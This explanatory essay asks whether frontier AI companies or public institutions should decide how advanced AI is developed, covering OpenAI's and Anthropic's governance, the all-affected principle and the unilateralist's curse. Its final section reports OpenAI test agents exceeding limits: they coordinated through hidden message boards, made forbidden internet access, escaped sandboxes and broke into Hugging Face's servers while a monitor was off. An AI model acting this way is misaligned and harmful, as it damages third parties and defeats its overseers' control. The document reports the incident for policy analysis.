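# Who should decide how advanced AI is developed: companies alone, or the wider public?

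## Who makes the big decisions about AI today

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google. Universities and governments play a small part. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025.

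An AI company makes a consequential development decision when it chooses to train, pause, release, withhold or restrict a model, and that choice may seriously affect people outside the company. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software changes the risk for every hospital that runs that software, even if the hospital has never bought an AI product. Many of the company's other decisions, such as prices or the look of an app, matter mainly to the company and its customers.

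### From training to release

Starting a training run is, by default, an ordinary management decision. A corporation's board picks the chief executive, who runs the company and so has authority over what it trains. More formal checks apply as the model becomes more capable. OpenAI has published its procedure for these checks, and its 2026 assessment of a model called Astra is a useful example.

OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company itself) and external deployment. During research, staff test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability or computing power at which extra safety duties begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if it significantly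 increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated High must have safeguards in place before release. For a Critical rating, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

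OpenAI first reported that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets, with no human directing it from one stage to the next. It was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and designed the stronger safeguards that the rating required.

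OpenAI generally starts with automated tests, and human experts may follow with deeper ones. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the results and judges whether the safeguards are enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

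Internal use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a model can hurt outsiders before anyone has decided to release it, and a law that covered only releases would not apply. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the company's account of one such case. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

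The rules for training itself are still being developed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

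At the end of the process, the company releases the model, restricts it to certain users or withholds it, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused training and withheld a model. Other developers have broadly similar policies on paper, though each company writes its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before protections are in place.

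### OpenAI's nonprofit and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. When it later built a business, the nonprofit's board kept control of it, including the power to dismiss the chief executive.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts the one time the board used that power. The directors fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the firing he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board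 would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive may give a board little control when staff and investors oppose the decision.

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state officials could object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Bonta. OpenAI dropped the original plan under pressure from both.

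In the version they accepted in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it, a share that KPBS (2025) put at $130 billion. Its control comes from a special class of stock and not from the size of that stake. The main conditions come from Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

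- The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but may attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
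- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the business's board.
- California's attorney general gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of the business's mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

California also gets regular meetings with both organisations, and either side can take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court. The states gained a say in who makes decisions at OpenAI and what those people may consider, but the company still makes those decisions, and neither attorney general gained the power to stop a model.

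Observers disagree about how independent those people are. Many directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since he saw no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 firing is arguably a counterexample, though it was reversed after four days. OpenAI has since kept some of the nonprofit's directors off the business's board. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the business's board but not vote on it.

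A committee like this also depends on what staff tell it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The letter is one side's account of a contested firing. Still, if they are right that staff are afraid, the committee could keep all the powers listed above and have less information to act on.

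### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought that form was too weak by itself. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, explains that the law lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. To address this, Anthropic created a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, now four of seven directors.

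Anthropic's board chose the original trustees, who now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The Trust is also less separate from the company than its design suggests. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

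Anthropic's founders also hold power. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its seven co-founders kept 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. For one designated seat of the four seats the Trust fills, a board committee can refuse the Trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the board's nominating committee.

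The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board has also been less solid than it sounds. When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. By October 2026 one of the Trust's seats was empty, leaving three Trust-appointed directors and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter then in force.

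It is unclear whether the Trust can stop a model's release. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions, with the Trust shaping them through its choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The board also has a safety and risk committee. But Stokel-Walker could not tell from the share prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board. OpenAI's arrangements are clearer on this point, though how independent they are is a separate question.

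### How far outsiders can be involved

Nearly everything described so far is self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. How much outsiders are involved can vary widely.

| Degree | What outsiders gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information about the decision | OpenAI publishes safety test results when it launches a major model |
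| Consultation | A chance to advise, which the company may ignore | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts for their opinion |
| Independent audit | Access to check the company's account | METR investigated the Hugging Face incident |
| Binding law | Duties that the company cannot drop when they become inconvenient | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to OpenAI's largest models |
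| Public veto or licence | Power to stop the decision in advance | A US drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new medicine |

These can overlap, since a law may require nothing more than disclosure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under the California act and the European Union's AI Act. The framework largely describes the company's own tests and procedures, and OpenAI still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under a veto or licence, unlike the rest, the company cannot go ahead until a public body agrees.

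Self-regulation can also operate under a public authority. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues, for example, that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

### Who speaks for the public

Outside auditors may be expert and honest, but nobody elects them, so involving them is not the same as involving the public. A representative institution, such as a parliament or an agency working under a parliament's laws, acts for the public and answers to it through elections.

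An elected legislature represents many constituencies, including the losing side of the last election, in a public debate. It makes general rules that bind every company, but it is slow. An elected executive, such as a president, can act within days and against a single company, but may do so in private and reverse course just as fast. Austin objects to AI policy made by the executive in the United States, arguing that it reflects neither a legislative choice nor a public vote. Jennings, one of the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI, was acting for all of humanity, but only Delaware's voters could remove her.

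A regulator's staff are unelected and get their authority from a statute. The public can influence them only through the politicians who write that statute and appoint the agency's leaders. But a regulator can build up technical knowledge and follow a company for years. That closeness risks regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated companies, often at the expense of smaller rivals. A large developer's request for strict rules, even if sincere, may help that developer because it can afford a compliance department that a start-up cannot.

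A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They resemble the public more closely than most parliaments do, and they have no campaigns to fund. But voters cannot remove them, which is one reason for an assembly to advise a legislature rather than replace it.

### Three positions

One position is that developers should be allowed to decide alone. Its defenders can point to the Trust and OpenAI's safety committee as real checks on companies, and argue that the people who build a model understand it best.

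The opposing view is that representative institutions should share the decision or hold it outright. If they shared it, a law could set conditions and let the company decide within them. If they held it outright, the company would need something like a licence. Austin wants governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. OpenAI has lent this view some support by urging governments to act quickly to establish democratic governance of frontier AI, though its proposals leave much room for dispute over how much control OpenAI would lose.

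The remaining position is that calls for regulation mostly alarm people and specify little. Someone could believe this and still want either companies or parliaments in charge. Austin, who favours democratic control, partly agrees, writing that few people have articulated a clear vision of a more democratic alternative. Readers can check this complaint against the documents. A call for regulation with real content should specify which body must act, which companies the rules would bind, what triggers the duty, and what happens to a company that ignores it.

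## The arguments for and against letting a developer decide alone

In most of the economy, the company that makes a product decides whether to sell it. People who want a different rule for frontier AI have to explain why outsiders deserve a say and why involving them would be worth the delay it might cause.

### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Applied to AI, it gives a short argument:

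1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. A decision to train or release a frontier model may affect almost everyone.
3. So almost everyone should have a say in that decision.

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl's version covered only governments, but many theorists now apply it to companies and even to individuals. Fung and Gray's example comes from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if Americans had voted to approve the project, the people with worse storms would have had no say.

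It is hard to work out who would be affected by a decision about releasing a model, because that depends on what the model turns out to do and on which way the decision goes. A release might expose one hospital to hackers, while withholding the model might deprive patients elsewhere of a new drug. The philosopher Robert Goodin's influential answer, from 2007, was to include everyone whom the decision might possibly affect, which often means the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle, but objects that it can then no longer serve its original purpose of defining an electorate. That objection has less force for frontier AI than for a zoning law. If a model really could harm people anywhere, "everyone" is a reasonable answer, but no institution exists in which everyone votes.

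In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that countries gave the vote to people who lived near each other because neighbours used to affect each other most, and that this is no longer reliably true. Goodin proposes an extra tier of government, limited to matters that cross borders and elected by everyone those matters affect. Each person would get one vote, which is fair if the body handles so many issues that people's stakes roughly even out. Goodin concedes that stakes don't even out for a body with a single job, such as a school board. A world AI regulator would have the same problem, because some people would have far more at stake than others. If votes depended on stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

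A defender of the companies can also use a gap in the argument. Goodin points out that the principle identifies who should vote on the questions that ought to go to a vote, but other principles have to settle which questions those are. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still maintain that releasing a model is a private matter, like publishing a book. Fung and Gray report a related argument from the political theorist Anna Stilz, who holds that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately govern themselves without being democratic. Her argument seems right about how a company treats its own members, but it is much less convincing for a decision whose worst effects would fall on strangers.

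The claim that people should have a say in whatever affects them is too broad. A new restaurant affects the one across the street, but nobody thinks the older restaurant's owner deserves a vote on whether it opens. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that arguments of this kind do not explain what is wrong with being affected. The claim can be repaired by limiting it to serious risks to things like life, health or livelihood. Consequential development decisions still qualify, since by definition they may seriously affect outsiders. For Fung and Gray, having a say can mean having a vote, but it can also mean having a right to speak at a hearing, or that the decision-maker has a legal duty to review the effects on other people. So the argument establishes that a developer owes outsiders some influence, but not what form that influence should take.

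### Who keeps the gains and who bears the risks

Freese (2026) argues in *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private* that a developer should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. The developer keeps much of the profit from moving quickly, while workers, governments and the public bear part of the risk. Their share of the risk is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. People who keep the gains and pass on the losses tend to accept too much risk.

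An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even with a perfect court system. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion and the release looks profitable. Liability could in principle make the company take the whole cost of an accident into account, but only if that cost is less than $500 billion.

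A developer doesn't capture all the benefits of its models either. A model that speeds up medical research might be worth far more to patients than its developer could ever charge, so a company worried about its reputation could be too cautious. Companies' incentives therefore differ from the public's without always making them reckless. For catastrophes, though, recklessness is the more plausible error, because a company's losses are limited however large the damage is.

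A tax on risky releases, compulsory insurance or a safety standard could all narrow the gap without a vote on each model. But a company can hardly set its own tax, so the argument favours binding law over consultation that the company may ignore.

### Power without a check

Another argument against letting a developer decide alone is that anyone who holds great power over other people should answer to someone able to stop them. Control of the most capable AI models gives a handful of executives that kind of power, so someone outside their companies should be able to stop them.

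This argument applies even to well-meaning executives. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation funded AIDS treatment in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal deaths rose, and some critics argue that the foundation's higher pay had drawn health workers away from ordinary care. Whether or not the critics are right about the cause, the people affected had little opportunity to influence the programme, even though the foundation meant well.

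Some of the executives accept the argument. In an interview broadcast by the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was deeply uncomfortable with "these decisions being made by a few companies ...". When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He gave this discomfort as one reason for supporting regulation. At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Critics of Amodei's later proposals suspect regulatory capture, but whatever his motive, it is true that no one elected him or Altman.

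Being unelected does not by itself disqualify a developer from deciding, since judges in many countries are unelected too. But judges work under laws that a legislature can change, and higher courts can overturn their rulings. AI companies mostly work under checks they designed themselves.

A more serious worry is that handing the decision to a government might only move the power somewhere worse. In a CBS interview in September 2026, Amodei said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and suggested some form of joint oversight by several elected governments. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote the same month that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, that Nadella wanted broad representation across countries, the industry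 and fields including academia. Such representation need not involve elections, and would presumably include Microsoft. The worry about power is still a reason to divide the decision among several bodies rather than give it all to a single agency under a single president.

### The unilateralist's curse

Simple probability supports the case for dividing decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. It took only one wealthy landowner, who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

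In one model of this decision, a project has a true value that nobody knows. Each of *N* agents wants what is best for everyone, estimates the value independently, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Suppose the project is harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which rises towards certainty as the group grows. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for everyone, even though it is the one most likely to have overestimated the project's value.

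Suppose that five developers can each release a dangerous model, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them may release it alone, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If a majority must agree, at least three have to make the mistake, and the chance falls to about 0.9 percent (0.81 percent for exactly three mistakes, 0.045 percent for four and 0.001 percent for five).

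A strict rule can block a model that is safe. If each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, a rule requiring unanimous approval blocks it 41 percent of the time.

| Rule for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One named developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
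| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a veto creates the same curse in reverse, because one member can block an action the group should take. They give the UN Security Council as an example. Unanimity could still be the right rule if a wrongful release would be vastly worse than a wrongful delay, but that is a judgement about the stakes that cannot be derived from the formula.

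These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently, which they probably don't. They train models in similar ways, run similar tests and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Suppose that all five make the same mistake 5 percent of the time because of a shared blind spot, and that each makes enough separate mistakes to keep its total error rate at 10 percent. The chance of a wrongful release under the any-one rule falls from 41 to about 28 percent. Under majority rule it rises from 0.9 to about 5 percent, because voting cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every rule in the table would give 10 percent. This is a good reason to include reviewers who don't share the developers' assumptions, rather than just more developers.

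Commercial pressure could also push all the estimates in the same direction. If each company had a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the model would be released 67 percent of the time when any one company could release it alone, and about 6 percent of the time when a majority had to agree.

One objection is that sensible agents would correct for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else has published, and the others' silence is evidence that they think publication is a bad idea. A rational scientist would therefore hold back more often. In one case, 15 scientists each judge the paper correctly 75 percent of the time and consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a good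 one. Each scientist in favour would then publish with a probability of about 15 percent. A harmful paper would still appear about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone followed their own impression and under 2 percent if they took a majority vote. Separate caution by each company therefore helps, but less than a joint decision.

Another objection is that many advances in history came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better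 than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that more defiance helped.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) distinguishes cases by whether safeguards catch mistakes before they do harm. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because the drug must go through years of trials before it reaches patients. Society often works well by letting people try things that most others think are foolish, provided such safeguards exist. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where they are missing, as with rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies, and wrote that future AI involved all three. Legislators have since begun to regulate AI, but a model can still do damage faster than a court or regulator can respond.

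The model fits AI decisions best when one company's action exposes everyone to the consequences and nobody can undo it, as when a developer publishes an AI system's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. It fits less well when a company releases a system to a few customers and can withdraw it the next day.

The argument also does not directly support democracy. A committee of five chief executives voting by majority would get the full benefit shown in the table. Bostrom and colleagues raise two doubts about such a committee. Its decisions may affect millions of people who have no vote. And a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who looked at the project early, thought it dangerous and never developed the ability, so the voters tend to be more optimistic. An AI company that declined to build frontier models on safety grounds, for example, would have no seat. A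 national parliament avoids some of that bias, but if each country decides separately, the most optimistic country can still go ahead alone, as the most optimistic company could.

### The case for the company

Six arguments are common on the other side. Each pair of premises below leads to the same conclusion, that the developer should decide alone.

| Argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Judging a model takes technical knowledge, and its developer has the most |
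| Speed | Some decisions cannot wait, and public bodies are slow |
| Secrecy | Details about a dangerous model help attackers, and involving more people spreads those details |
| Property | Owners may do what they like with their products, and the company owns the model |
| Rivals abroad | If careful developers have to wait for permission, less careful foreign ones will overtake them, which would be worse |
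| Markets and liability | Unsafe products cost a company customers and lawsuits, and that is reason enough for it to take care |

### Expertise and the competence of voters

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, argued in an interview with the Economist in summer 2026 that it is hard for a government official without deep technical understanding to know whether a model should be released. Developers do usually know more about their own models than anyone else.

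But deciding whether to release a model means judging both how likely it is to cause harm, which is largely a technical question, and how much risk is worth taking for the benefits, and for whom. A structural engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse, but this expertise doesn't give the engineer any special right to decide how much risk the people who drive over it should accept.

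Some philosophers doubt that the public would make even the second judgement well. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that one vote almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to inform themselves, and many reason like sports fans. He also argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent political decisions, and defends giving more political power to those who know more. His argument challenges giving every voter an equal say, but it does little to support letting AI companies decide alone. If the right to competent decisions also covers decisions made by powerful companies, a developer would have to show that it decides competently and in good faith, and its financial interest would count against it.

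Hélène Landemore reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large group of people who think differently can make better decisions than a small group of cleverer people who think alike, because members of the diverse group notice each other's mistakes. Part of the case rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 voters each have a 51 percent chance of choosing the better of two options, and they err independently, the majority chooses correctly about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 49 percent chance, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. This part of the case therefore depends on whether voters are more accurate than a coin toss, and nobody knows whether they would be on a question like the release of a frontier model.

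Few people propose a referendum on each AI model. For new medicines, voters elect politicians, who set up an agency and staff it with pharmacologists to assess them. The argument that developers have the most expertise is a strong reason to give a public body technical staff and access to the developer's evidence. It would justify leaving the public out only if no such body could ever learn enough, which seems unlikely because the body could hire experts from the same open market as companies.

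### Speed, secrecy and ownership

The need to act quickly is a good reason to let a company shut down a model on its own. A company that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to do this without asking anyone, and hardly anybody proposes otherwise. Releases are less often urgent, though some are, such as the release of a model that could help defenders during a cyberattack. A legislature can also write general rules in advance, which an agency or the company then applies quickly. That works less well if the technology changes faster than lawmakers can revise the rules, which could well happen with AI.

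The unilateralist's curse is an argument for secrecy. Suppose 100 people know how to get around a model's safeguards, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the method. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63 percent. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that sharing information, their simplest cure for the curse, can itself be the dangerous act. This is an argument against publishing everything or briefing a whole parliament, but only a weak one against briefing a few cleared inspectors, since hundreds of the company's employees may already know the same things.

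Ownership is the weakest of the six arguments when the question is whether to release a model. Owning a car doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much danger other road users should accept, and Freese makes the same point about models. Ownership is a stronger argument when a company wants to withhold a model. Refusing to release it imposes no risk on anyone, so a government needs a much better justification for compelling release than for preventing it.

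### Rivals abroad

A foreign rival is a reason not to slow down too much, whoever is deciding, so it does not obviously favor letting a company decide. Governments can also take foreign competitors into account, and they have intelligence services and diplomats to help. A company also has a commercial interest in believing that the race is close.

Waiting may still hand the lead to someone less careful. If so, a national licensing system could leave the world worse off even if every decision it made was sensible. The rules should then cover more than one country, which is hard to achieve. According to Huamani, Amodei wants the United States and its allies to coordinate with authoritarian governments too, and has acknowledged how difficult it would be to get China's cooperation. This may be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to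 do the same. Altman, who also supports slower development, has written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

### Markets, liability and review by competitors

In September 2026, Amodei and several other executives called for a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected the idea. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace and can do so on its own, and he pointed to the "significant liability" companies face if their models cause harm. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued that each company should set its own pace and release a model once it is sure customers will value it. Huamani reports that Huang thinks market forces already serve as regulation and that "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown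 could reduce its sales.

Market pressure works when customers can see a product's faults and suffer from them. A chatbot that gives bad answers loses users, so its maker fixes it. Most of the risks behind calls for a slowdown don't work this way. The victim of a cyberattack may never have bought the model that made it possible, and the buyer may be the attacker. A company can also cause harm before it has anything to sell, as when OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

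Liability covers some of these cases, because a victim can sue without having been a customer. But the victim must trace the harm to a particular model and prove fault, which is difficult if a criminal used the model and covered their tracks. Liability also applies only after the damage is done and, as shown earlier, stops working once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore decent for ordinary accidents but poor for catastrophes.

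Nobody forces a lab to hurry, but a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and the faster lab still exposes everyone to the risk. This is a problem for the claim that every lab can simply choose a safe pace.

Musk prefers a middle course between a developer deciding alone and public control, in which competitors would get a week or two to review a new model before release. They have knowledge that officials may lack, and Musk thinks they also have an incentive to "keep the others honest". The idea is attractive for finding faults, because rivals may catch problems that the developer missed or would prefer not to disclose.

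Rival companies are less suitable as judges. A rival gains from delaying a competitor's product, and xAI would be one of the reviewers. Over time the companies might instead learn to go easy on each other, since each will need approval for its own next model. They would also share many blind spots, and extra votes add least when reviewers miss the same things. Musk's suggestion also leaves open whether a developer could release a model over the reviewers' objections. If it could, the review would be only consultation. If it could not, the rivals would have a veto over a competitor, and most countries would want a public authority to supervise that.

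### Whether the public ever agreed to the project

Nearly all of these arguments are about who should control more capable AI, on the assumption that someone will build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely does not make that assumption. In November 2026, after a news report that some Anthropic staff favoured handing decisions to AI systems, Amodei replied that a constant theme of their essays was the need for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, answered that a legitimate process for a technology this important would start with whether to build it at all. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," Lovely wrote. On this view, a company that offers the public a say in how people use AI has already made the main decision, whether to build it, without them.

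One argument for letting a developer decide alone is that nobody voted for the car or the internet either. Democracies generally let people build things until a legislature forbids it, and any parliament could have forbidden advanced AI. But not forbidding something is only a weak form of consent, especially where legislators had little information about what the companies were building. Amodei also can't easily compare AI with ordinary inventions, because, as Lovely notes, he pursued the technology while believing that it threatened human extinction. Lovely asks how people would react to an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

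Lovely's prediction that the public would vote no is a separate claim that needs evidence from polls or an actual vote. Lovely also concludes that Amodei would never accept being fully subordinate to any government, but this goes further than the quotations support. When CBS asked him about giving the technology up to the government, Amodei was unsure about "handing over" but open to "some kind of joint governance".

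The criticism of timing is harder to answer. In February 2026 Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have, but that this would not work today because legislatures are too slow. In September he said that joint oversight by elected governments would be "the work of years". By Lovely's account, he has also written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the companies will make the most important decisions before the institutions meant to share in those decisions exist.

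## OpenAI pauses training and withholds a model in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model it had planned to release, without an order from any public body. These months are a good test of how well a developer can restrain itself, because OpenAI published a lot about them and outsiders investigated part of what happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

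The trouble began with an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI tested models with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use, to learn what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up.

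The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages to the sandboxes |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4 to 8 | Agents overload the server and it fails. The security team rebuilds it, and the leaders in charge don't realise that agents had been using it to communicate |
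| July 8 | Agents taking the ExploitGym test set up a new message board |
| July 10 to 12 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face passwords, then use previously unknown flaws to take over some of its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 and 20 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI, and its investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

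Hugging Face therefore told the public about the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but it was not running the monitor on these evaluations. It later ran the monitor on the records and concluded that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This weakens the argument from expertise, because OpenAI knew more about its models than anyone else and still missed the warning signs in May and left the monitor off.

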